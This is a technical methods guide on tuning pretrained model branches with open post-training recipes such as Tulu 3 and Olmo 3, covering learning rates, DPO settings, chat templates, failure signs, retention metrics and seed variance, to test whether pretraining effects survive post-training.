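A high-scoring recipe suits a developer who wants the best assistant, but it can make it harder for an experimenter to tell whether a difference between branches survives post-training. Training on two million conversations written by much stronger models teaches every branch the same skills and habits. If the pretraining intervention concerned one of those habits, the recipe may overwhelm its effect.

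If an effect disappears under the full Olmo 3 recipe, that result is still informative for a claim about deployment. A company that trains an assistant will use heavy post-training, so the effect would probably be of little use to it. But the result is little help in working out why the effect disappeared, or whether pretraining influenced the assistant before the later stages. A light recipe, such as SFT on SmolTalk or on a fixed random sample of the Tulu 3 data, leaves more of the base model's tendencies observable. No company would release the resulting model, but it can follow a conversation, so the group can ask it questions directly.

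Even the heavy open recipes are lighter than what companies now do. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk by Tulu 3's first author, describes modern post-training as many rounds of generating synthetic replies, scoring them and training on them. Lambert warns that the resources required are quickly making complete post-training at the frontier less accessible. An effect that survives the Olmo 3 recipe has therefore survived post-training closer to that of a 2025 open assistant than to that of a current commercial one.

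For branches of about one or two billion parameters, Tulu 3 is probably the best default. Its data is varied and not dominated by very long reasoning, Ai2 has tuned a one-billion-parameter model with a close variant, and earlier pretraining studies such as *DAiSy* used its SFT data, which makes comparison easier. Below that size, SmolLM2 is the safer choice. At 7 billion parameters, the Olmo 3 Instruct route is a better fit, and the Think route is worth running only if the claim is about reasoning models. A group that can run two recipes learns most from a light one and a heavy one, because if a difference appears under the first and disappears under the second, the heavier training removed or hid it.

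### Why the safety data needs a close look

The safety data in a recipe can teach the same behaviour that a pretraining intervention was meant to change. When Lambert and colleagues left this data, about 12% of the total, out of the Tulu 3 SFT mixture, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. If an experimenter's added documents raise refusals by five points in the base model, the 111,000 direct demonstrations in the safety data could easily bring every branch up to the same ceiling.

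The score of 74.7 is also high for a model trained without the labelled safety examples. The remaining conversations presumably contain refusals written by the assistants that produced the replies. Deleting the labelled rows therefore doesn't remove all safety training, and a group that needs a model without any has to search the rest of the data for refusals too.

Counting rows isn't enough, because the same prompts can teach different behavior when paired with different responses. The Olmo 3 Think mixture reuses the safety prompts from Tulu 3, but Ettinger and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and replies for them. The 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 65.8 on safety after SFT. That figure isn't directly comparable with Tulu 3's 93.1, given the different base model and the added reasoning, but the gap is a reason not to assume that shared prompts produce similar assistants.

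The contents of a recipe's datasets matter most when the intervention concerns AI systems themselves. CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 examples in Tulu 3 that also appears in Olmo 3, covers requests a model should decline for reasons other than harm. Some of these requests treat the model as a person, such as by asking about its feelings or its body, and the replies teach the model how to describe itself. Both recipes also include a few hundred examples about the assistant's name and maker. Before training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, but not the 7-billion-parameter one, the team removed replies in which the assistant claimed to be another model. Researchers who added documents about AI to the pretraining text should read these examples and decide whether to keep them before the first run.

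Experimenters can analyse open training data as well as read it. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's post-training stack to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. An experimenter could use such methods to find which examples create a fault or erase a difference introduced in pretraining.

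### Where to stop

Stopping after SFT tests whether a difference between branches remains after they all train on the same replies. This takes the least compute and is often enough for claims about abilities, but it can mislead, since the branches in Lu and colleagues' experiment separated only under DPO. Stopping after DPO tests whether the branches respond alike to the same comparisons. Only a run that includes reinforcement learning tests whether a difference remains when each branch trains on its own answers, so that the branches no longer see the same text.

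The same training stage can raise a score in one recipe and lower it in another. Safety fell after both DPO and RLVR in Tulu 3, but in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model it rose from 65.8 to 67.7 after DPO and to 70.7 after reinforcement learning. Scores can also depend on how long a stage runs. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, with more passes over the same dataset, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A claim that an effect "survives RL" should therefore include the number of steps.

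Skipping a stage affects the stages after it. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came directly after SFT. Stage order also varies between recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published checkpoints for Apertus 1.5, another open model, which applies reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage. A checkpoint taken after DPO has therefore already had reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5, but not in Tulu 3.

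A group that plans to run the whole recipe should save and test every branch after each stage. The extra work is mostly evaluation, which took 10–20% of the compute when Ettinger and colleagues developed their 7-billion-parameter recipe. Without the intermediate tests, a null result at the end could mean that either SFT or reinforcement learning removed the difference, and the group couldn't tell which.

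## Fitting the recipe to a small model

Tulu 3 (Lambert et al.) chose its settings for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and even those two sizes needed different learning rates. An experimental branch is often much smaller and has usually seen far less text, so copying the settings can distort its results. If the learning rate is too low, the tuned branch stays close to its base model, and a pretraining difference seems to survive only because little tuning has taken place. If the rate is too high, tuning can damage what the branch learned in pretraining, including the effect under study.

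### Learning rate and batch size

The batch size is the number of examples in each weight update, and the learning rate sets the size of the update. *SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) adapted the Tulu 3 recipe to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 base model and compared settings by the ratio of learning rate to batch size. With a high ratio, each example moves the weights further.

| | SmolTulu, high ratio | SmolTulu, low ratio | Tulu 3, 8B | Tulu 3, 70B |
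|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SFT batch size | 8 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| SFT ratio (× 10⁻⁶) | 11.25 | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| DPO learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DPO batch size | 12 | 32 | 128 | 128 |

After SFT, the high-ratio model scored 49.0 on GSM8K and 61.0 on IFEval, compared with 42.8 and 47.8 for the low-ratio model. The low-ratio model did better on ARC (55.6 against 51.0) and HellaSwag (67.5 against 61.5), so the best ratio depended on the task. Both models used the same base model and SFT data, so the training settings alone produced the 13-point gap on IFEval. Most pretraining interventions would probably produce a smaller one.

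Alrashed also swept learning rates and batch sizes on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, where high ratios of learning rate to batch size worked better for ARC and GSM8K, and low ratios for HellaSwag and IFEval. At 1.7 billion parameters, ARC did better with the low ratio and IFEval with the high one. A sweep on the smaller model would therefore have led to the wrong setting for the larger one on two of the four tests.

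In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) apparently reached the opposite conclusion. They tuned Granite 7B, an IBM base model, on the Tulu 2 data, once with Tulu's batch size of 128 and once with 3,840. The larger batch scored higher on MMLU (50 against 48), on the reasoning set BBH (44 against 40) and on GSM8K (28 against 25), and one point lower on TruthfulQA. With the larger batch and their preferred learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is about 2,000 times lower than in the high-ratio SmolTulu model.

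These gains are small, and Pareja and colleagues used a single random seed. In their batch-size experiments on other data, they also gave each run about the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches could train on more examples. The best MMLU checkpoint came after 3.7 million examples with a batch size of 3,840 and after 2.1 million with a batch size of 128.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) helps to reconcile the two results. It covers nine base models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, tuned on four companies' task data with 5,000 examples in each run. When the amount of data is fixed, a smaller batch makes more updates and reaches a lower loss. Small batches may therefore have done better in one study and large batches in the other partly because the runs received different amounts of training.

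O'Neill and colleagues also found that the best learning rate barely depended on batch size. When the batch doubled, the best rate rose by about 17% in the smaller Qwen3 models and did not rise at all in the Llama models. If the ratio of learning rate to batch size were what mattered, the best rate would double too. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), a study of LoRA, searched for the best learning rate at each batch size while holding the number of examples fixed. It concludes that batch size has its own effect, though it does not entirely rule out the number of updates as a cause. The simplest way to compare branches is to fix the batch size, for example at Tulu 3's 128, and search only over the learning rate.

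### Why a briefly trained model needs a higher rate

The length of pretraining may matter more than the number of parameters. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch and tuned them on the Tulu 3 SFT data. They also tuned several released base models on that data and searched for the best learning rate for each.

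| Base model | Best SFT learning rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 2, 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.2B, trained from scratch on 24 billion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The models trained from scratch needed 10 to 20 times the learning rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and at least 80 times the rate in the Tulu 3 recipe. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, but the models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the comparison isn't controlled. The best rate also depended on the pretraining optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Models pretrained with the newer Muon optimizer did best at twice the rate of those pretrained with the standard AdamW.

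Models of the same size can also need very different learning rates. Pareja and colleagues got their best results at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with Granite 7B and at 1 × 10⁻⁶ with Mistral 7B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's OLMo 2 models needed much higher learning rates for SFT and DPO than the Llama 3.1 models in Tulu 3.

A group should therefore search for the tuning rate on its own base models, as Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of one and eight billion parameters with several learning-rate schedules, then tuned each model on Tulu 3 data at eight rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻³. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one with a constant pretraining rate was 0.8 points behind the best alternative before SFT and 1.1 points ahead after it. Because they searched for the tuning rate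 separately for each model, the reversal is unlikely to come from a rate that happened to suit one schedule.

For a branch pretrained on tens of billions of tokens, five or six learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻³ are a reasonable start. For a released base model of one or two billion parameters, a range of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ should be enough. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range, the group should extend the range.

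Validation loss is a fair guide for choosing an SFT learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a given model, dataset and tuning method, runs with lower validation loss generally did better on the task. Yano and colleagues preferred to use AlpacaEval scores, because the model with the lowest loss is not always the best assistant.

### DPO needs its own search

Validation loss is a much worse guide for DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) covers five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each tuned on the Olmo 3 Instruct data with at least nine combinations of learning rate and β. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest validation loss scored worst on chat tests.

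Bad settings can also cancel the benefit of the stage. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination finished 176 Elo points above the SFT checkpoint, where Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons of replies. The worst finished about 295 points below the best, and so below the SFT checkpoint. A group that copied such settings might conclude that DPO had erased a pretraining effect when DPO had actually damaged the model.

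Settings from a neighbouring model size are not safe to reuse either. Mahadik and colleagues found that combinations ranked similarly on chat tests in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and similarly among the three larger models, but the ranking tended to reverse between the two groups. The combination with the best average across all tests at 1.7 billion parameters had the worst at 4 billion.

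Short runs on the target model worked better. The ranking after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 in the three smaller models, and at 0.76 and 0.63 in the two larger ones. Mahadik and colleagues ran every model with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, which is a sensible first grid. They trained each combination with only one seed, so small differences between neighbouring combinations may be noise. The β values are for the ordinary DPO loss, so they should not replace the 5 in Tulu 3's length-normalized version.

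Very small models need carefully chosen tests. Two language-model judges ranked the combinations almost identically for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but disagreed at 0.6 billion. The smallest model's replies may have been too similar in quality for the judges to tell apart.

### Adding the chat template

A base model's training data usually doesn't include the template's markers. If the recipe adds them as new tokens, each one needs a new vector in the model's embedding table, and these vectors start with arbitrary values. A common remedy is to set each new vector to the average of the existing ones. Another is to write the markers in ordinary characters, which the tokenizer splits into existing tokens. Either method works for a comparison if every branch uses the same one.

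New tokens are a problem with LoRA because it often leaves the embedding table frozen. The LoRA runs in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tulu 2 paper, applied updates only to the attention and feedforward layers. With that setup, a new token would keep its starting vector throughout training. The group should either train the embedding table as well or avoid new tokens.

SFT code normally computes the loss only on the assistant's text, as in Zhao et al. and Mahadik et al. The loss must include the marker that ends the reply, or the model never learns to stop. Mahadik et al. also saved the chat template with each SFT checkpoint and reloaded it for DPO, which prevents a mismatch between stages.

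### Data, length and epochs

Before cutting the data, a group should check for broken rows. Mahadik and colleagues dropped conversations with missing or invalid text from the Olmo 3 Instruct SFT set, which reduced it from 2.15 million to 1.94 million conversations. Code without this filter might train on some of those rows as empty replies.

A random tenth of the Tulu 3 SFT data is about 94,000 examples, or 734 updates per epoch at a batch size of 128. Sampling a tenth of each category keeps the proportions the same and leaves about 11,000 safety examples. If the group can train for longer, it should add new examples before repeating old ones. O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different examples, keeping the total amount of training the same, and validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

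Examples also have to fit the model's context, the longest text it can process at once. Zhao and colleagues' small models had a context of 4,096 tokens, so the team packed several short conversations into each sequence of that length without splitting any of them. The Olmo 3 Instruct recipe allows 32,000 tokens, but most of its conversations are far shorter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later Ai2 model tuned on nearly the same data, lists 3.4 billion tokens for 2.15 million conversations, an average of about 1,600 tokens each.

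*OLMo* (2024) reports that Ai2 split long conversations into 2,048-token pieces for its first OLMo model. This keeps all the text, but some pieces start without the original question. Cutting off the end of a long reply removes its end marker, so a model trained on many such examples gets less practice at stopping. For a small model, it is usually simpler to leave out conversations that don't fit.

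Two epochs are a reasonable upper limit. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, most steeply in their 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training for longer could also hurt general instruction following. In one 8-billion-parameter model tuned on customer-support data, IFEval accuracy fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. Each of their datasets covered a single task, so a broad mixture like Tulu 3 may cause less damage.

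### LoRA or full fine-tuning

For branches of one or two billion parameters, full fine-tuning takes little enough compute to be the default. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the loss reduction from full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 matched comparisons. The gap was widest in the smallest models. Their datasets were also far smaller than Tulu 3's, and LoRA's small added update may fit 939,000 varied examples less well than 5,000 similar ones.

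LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best LoRA rate was about 1 × 10⁻³ at every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Rank sets the size of the update that LoRA adds; a rank of 64 was enough, and 32 was nearly as good. A LoRA run at a full fine-tuning rate would change the model very little, so it could make a pretraining difference look more durable than it is.

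### Why reinforcement learning needs SFT first

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every sampled answer earns the same reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per prompt, the chance that at least one is correct is 57% if the model succeeds one time in ten, 8% if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and less than 1% if it succeeds one time in a thousand. A small base model may be able to solve some of the problems but still fail because it doesn't state its final answer in the format the grading program checks for. SFT teaches that format and raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

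The signal can be weak even after SFT. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO with four answers per prompt on two 1.2-billion-parameter models they had pretrained on 193 billion tokens. After SFT, the models solved 4.2% and 8.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500, and GRPO added only three to four points. The same procedure raised the released 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 51% to about 78%. At a 4.2% success rate, at most 16% of groups of four would contain a right answer, and fewer if the successes were concentrated in the easiest problems.

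Alrashed left RLVR out of SmolTulu because a proper search for settings needed too much compute, and suggested that sparse rewards make the stage harder for small models. A team can check for sparse rewards before starting a run by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred training prompts and counting the prompts that get both right and wrong answers. If only a few percent do, easier problems, more samples per prompt or more SFT on worked solutions should help.

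The check should cover every branch. When success is rare, the number of useful prompts is roughly proportional to the success rate, so a branch that succeeds 2% of the time gets about twice as much training signal as one at 1%. Reinforcement learning could then widen a small difference in ability between branches for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### What tuning costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to compute how each weight should change. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size Tice and colleagues used, 4 billion tokens of tuning data require

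$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

An H100, a data-centre GPU, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job, so the tuning takes about 115 H100-hours. Pretraining the model reportedly took about 20,000 hours. One tuning run therefore adds about 0.6% to the pretraining compute, and pretraining one more branch would use as much compute as about 170 tuning runs. Tuning a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same data takes only about 20 hours.

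The rule gives a lower bound because it ignores padding, communication between GPUs, the extra compute for long sequences, and the compute for generating answers during reinforcement learning. The compute totals that Mahadik and colleagues published work out to about 17 H100-hours per DPO run for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures exclude evaluation, which took 29% of the combined compute for training and evaluation.

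Even if tuning takes several times the calculated compute, a group can search for settings, tune each branch with several random seeds and try a second recipe, all with much less compute than another branch would take. Searching eight learning rates on a tenth of the data takes less compute than one full run. The best rate can shift with the amount of data, though. O'Neill and colleagues saw it roughly double between their datasets with the fewest and the most tokens, so the best two candidates are worth testing in full-length runs.

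### Signs that tuning has failed

A failed run can be mistaken for a scientific result. If two broken models both give empty replies, they score the same on a test of behaviour, and the effect of their different pretraining seems to have vanished. Before any large test, someone should read about 50 replies from each branch and record how many are empty, how many repeat themselves and how many finish with the end marker.

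| Sign | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Empty replies | The test prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn; the training data contains empty replies | Compare the exact tokens in a training example and a test prompt; remove broken rows |
| Looping replies | The learning rate is too high; the model always picks the most likely next token | Cut the rate by a factor of two to four; sample at a moderate temperature; see whether the base model loops too |
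| Replies that run past their end | The loss skips the end marker; truncation removed it; its vector is frozen; the test code waits for a different token | Check the loss mask and the stop setting; drop overlong examples; train the embedding table |
| IFEval score close to the base model's | The learning rate is too low; training was too short; the test omits the chat template | Triple the rate; confirm that validation loss fell; apply the template |
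| DPO model worse than its SFT checkpoint | Poor learning rate or β | Run the nine-combination grid for 30% of training |
| Reward stays flat in reinforcement learning | Nearly all groups are all wrong | Use easier prompts, larger groups or more SFT |

An IFEval score near the base model's is a warning sign only if the base model scores badly. Some released base models already follow instructions well. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, tuning on a single task lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 78%. A branch trained only on web text should start much lower and improve clearly.

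If the cause isn't obvious, the group can run the same code on a released base model. SmolLM2-1.7B is a good choice because Alrashed's two versions scored 48 and 61 on IFEval after SFT on the Tulu 3 data. A much lower score would suggest a fault in the code or settings. Ai2 recommends its separate OLMES package for evaluation, since it no longer maintains the evaluations built into open-instruct.

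If SmolLM2 tunes normally and the branch does not, the branch may have had too little pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' models with 24 billion tokens of pretraining scored only 22% to 24% on MMLU after tuning, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Changing the tuning settings is unlikely to make MMLU useful for comparing such models, so the group needs easier tests or longer pretraining.

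## Arranging the runs and calculating what survives

Once the recipe trains one branch properly, the group should run it unchanged on all of them, so that any difference afterwards comes from pretraining or chance. The group then has to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce, and find a fair way to compare the gap between branches before and after tuning.

### What every branch should share

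Every branch needs the same examples in the same order, so the group should fix the random seed that shuffles them and run any filters once, before the first branch starts. The branches should also share the same chat template, method of adding any new tokens, learning rate, batch size and way of adding up the loss.

All branches should stop after the same number of updates, with the learning rate at the end of its schedule. If each branch's best checkpoint is kept instead, the branches receive different amounts of tuning, and part of each "best" score is luck.

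Reinforcement learning can't fully meet this standard because each branch trains on its own answers. The group can still give every branch the same prompts in the same order, with the same number of answers per prompt and the same number of steps.

### One setting for all branches, or the best one for each

The same learning rate does more damage to a model with longer pretraining, so a shared rate may not affect all branches equally. Springer and colleagues tried searching for the best rate for each of their small models, but this helped only sometimes. Even with rates chosen for performance on the tuning task, long pretraining led to worse web-text predictions after tuning on school mathematics, Python code and two classification sets. A model with longer pretraining can avoid the damage if a lower rate is enough to learn the task, but some tasks need a higher one.

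Using the same setting for every base model measures what one recipe does to each, while choosing a setting for each measures what a developer would get by tuning it well. For branches that differ only in a small share of their text, the best learning rates should be nearly the same, so a fixed setting is simpler and leaves fewer choices that could influence the result. The group can choose the setting with the lowest average validation loss over all branches, then repeat the comparison at half and double the learning rate. If the gap between branches changes sign, the result depends on the setting, and the group should report that.

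Separate searches make more sense when the branches differ in pretraining length, schedule or optimizer. Each branch should then get the same grid and number of trials. The group should choose each branch's winner by validation loss or general ability, never by the behaviour under study. Picking the least sycophantic run of every branch, for instance, could remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

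### Retention in percentage points and in log-odds

Retention is the gap between two branches after tuning, divided by the gap before it. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the rates at which branches A and B misbehave before tuning, and $p'_A$ and $p'_B$ the rates afterwards. In percentage points,

$$R_{\text{points}} = \frac{p'_A - p'_B}{p_A - p_B}$$

The alternative is to convert each rate to log-odds first. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

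$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad R_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p'_A) - \operatorname{logit}(p'_B)}{\operatorname{logit}(p_A) - \operatorname{logit}(p_B)}$$

The two versions can give very different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Branch A | Branch B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.98 |
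| After tuning | 15% | 8% | 7 | 0.71 |
| Retention | | | 35% | 72% |

After tuning, the effect is about two-thirds smaller in percentage points, but most of it remains in log-odds. The odds of misbehaviour were 2.7 times as high in branch A as in branch B before tuning, and 2.0 times as high after it.

Much of the disagreement is a floor effect. Tuning made misbehaviour rarer in both branches, and rates close to zero leave little room for a gap. A small gap in probability around a rate $p$ is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the gap in log-odds. That factor is 0.21 at the average rate before tuning (30%) and 0.10 at the average rate after tuning (11.5%), so the lower rates alone would roughly halve the gap in percentage points. The rest of the fall comes from the smaller gap in log-odds.

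Retention in points is not enough on its own. Suppose that tuning the same two base models had instead cut the odds of misbehaviour to a fifth of their original value in both branches. The rates would then be 11.8% and 4.8%, which is again a gap of 7 points and a retention of 35%. But retention in log-odds would be 100%, because tuning would have reduced the odds by the same proportion in both branches.

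Log-odds become unreliable when a rate is very close to zero. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, one branch received its documents about well-behaved AI late in training. Before tuning, it chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the control, a gap of 4.5 in log-odds. If the branch's true rate were half a percentage point higher, the gap would be 4.0. At a rate of exactly zero, log-odds are undefined. A common fix is to add half a count to both outcomes, but the result then depends heavily on the number of questions.

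A group should therefore report both figures, along with the four rates behind them. Points are the better measure of practical consequences, since a 7-point gap means 7 more bad replies per 100 test prompts. Log-odds are better for judging whether tuning acted differently on the two branches or lowered the behaviour similarly in both. The same problem arises near 100%, for example when safety training brings every branch close to perfect refusal.

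Retention is also unreliable when the gap between the base models is small relative to its uncertainty. If the base models differ by 2 points and the uncertainty is 3 points, the ratio could take almost any value, and the tuned gap alone is more informative. The range is wide even when the starting gap is large. If both gaps in the invented example had a standard error of 2 points, and the errors were independent, retention in points would be 35% with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 56%. A retention below zero means that the branches have swapped order, and one above 100% means that the gap has grown.

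### How many runs to make

Retraining a model with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same roughly 15,000 instruction examples, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A range of nine points over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points.

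The error bars in most papers reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar. Tice and colleagues' error bars also omit the variation between runs, because they show the variation between eight versions of the prompt.

Pretraining adds its own variation. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of a model at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each with a different seed. Average accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models were clear outliers, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss. If one of those runs had been a branch in an experiment, its poor scores could have been mistaken for an effect of the pretraining data. Copies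 with similar average scores also disagreed on many individual questions, with an agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Repeating the tuning reduces only part of this noise. Let $s_{\text{pre}}$ be the standard deviation of a tuned score due to the pretraining run, and $s_{\text{post}}$ the standard deviation due to the tuning run. With one pretraining run per branch and $k$ tuning runs of each, the variance of the gap between two branches is

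$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = 2\left(s_{\text{pre}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{post}}^2}{k}\right)$$

The 2 is there because the gap involves two branches, each with its own noise. Only the tuning term is divided by $k$, since all $k$ runs start from the same base model and share whatever luck it had. With $n$ pretraining runs per branch, the whole expression is divided by $n$. If $s_{\text{pre}}$ is 3 points and $s_{\text{post}}$ is 4 points, the results are:

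| Pretraining runs per branch | Tuning runs per base model | Variance | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 5 | 24.4 | 4.9 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 18 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 5 | 12.2 | 3.5 points |

A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold is 14 points with one tuning run and 10 with five, and no number of tuning runs could bring it below 8. With this much noise and only one pretraining run per branch, the 7-point gap in the invented example would therefore remain inconclusive.

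Five tuning runs are still worth doing, because they reduce the standard error about as much as a second pretraining run and take far less compute. How much they help depends on how large the tuning noise is relative to the pretraining noise. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same Tulu 3 tuning with two seeds each, and attributed 49% of the variance in average refusal to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the tuning seed. If those proportions are typical, extra tuning runs help somewhat less than they do in the table.

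A group with one pretraining run per branch can measure $s_{\text{post}}$ but not $s_{\text{pre}}$. It can estimate $s_{\text{pre}}$ by tuning public models that differ only in their pretraining seed, or by pretraining just the control two more times. It should not present the variation between tuning runs as the full uncertainty about the intervention's effect.

The formula also assumes that the branches' errors are independent. If both branches start from the same random weights and see the shared documents in the same order, they may share some error, which cancels out in the gap. With a correlation of 0.5 between their pretraining errors, the pretraining term halves, and the standard error with five tuning runs falls from 4.9 to 3.9 points. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish this paired design from an unpaired one, in which the analyst assumes no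 correlation. Assuming no correlation is cautious unless the errors are negatively correlated.

Sellam and colleagues also describe a way to calculate the uncertainty without a formula. The analyst randomly samples the pretraining seeds and the test questions, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the gap. Doing this thousands of times gives a range that covers both sources of chance. In a paired design, the analyst draws both models from a seed together, so the range accounts for any luck they share. With only two or three seeds, the range is rough.

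Even three paired seeds can show which effects are fragile. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three-billion-parameter models trained with and without a short first phase on artificial data. The main benefit kept its direction and size across all three seeds. A smaller benefit, in repeating text word for word, appeared in two seeds but not the third.

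Repeated tuning runs should vary every source of randomness, such as the order of the data and the initial values of any LoRA weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that an estimate using about a fiftieth of the ideal estimate's compute came closer to it when they varied more sources of randomness. Within each repeat, all branches should still use the same seed.

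The choice of test also matters. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small models predict the best pretraining data for larger ones, measured how much each test's scores varied between three seeds and between different datasets. Some tests worked well because their scores varied little between seeds, and others because their scores differed widely between datasets. A pilot with the control and one branch, each tuned three times, can show whether a test has either advantage.

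### The crossed design

If a group tunes its branches with only one recipe, it can't tell whether the surviving gap between them depends on that recipe. In a crossed design, the group tunes every branch with every recipe, so two branches and two recipes make four combinations.

To extend the invented example, suppose a light recipe leaves the branches at 30% and 15%, and the heavy one leaves them at 15% and 8%. The gap is 15 points under the light recipe and 7 under the heavy one. The 8-point difference between those gaps is the interaction between pretraining and recipe. Part of it is again a floor effect, since the gaps are closer in relative size when measured in log-odds, at 0.89 and 0.71.

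Each base model appears under both recipes, so luck that shifts all of its scores equally cancels out of the interaction. The variance of the interaction is then $4s_{\text{post}}^2/k$, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points with five tuning runs per combination and the same $s_{\text{post}}$ of 4. A group with one pretraining run per branch can therefore measure how the recipe changes the gap between its particular models more precisely than it can measure the gap itself. Another pair of pretraining runs might respond to the recipes differently.

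Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice like those psychologists study in people. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets separately, using three random seeds for each pairing, which produced 12 tuned models. The datasets were Tulu 2, which Ai2 had used to tune OLMo, and Flan, which Google had used to tune T5.

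The tests covered 32 biases. For 30 of them, there were 1,000 tests each, and every test compared two versions of a workplace decision. In one anchoring test, the model decides what share of some testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. In one version it gives only the share, and in the other it first answers whether the share will be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, signed so that the expected human bias is positive.

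Individual scores varied widely between runs. Three OLMo models tuned on the same Tulu 2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, although their MMLU scores were all 45% or 46%. Single runs could therefore have led to opposite conclusions about that bias. Averages over three seeds were more informative, but their correlation with the scores of the original tuned models was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

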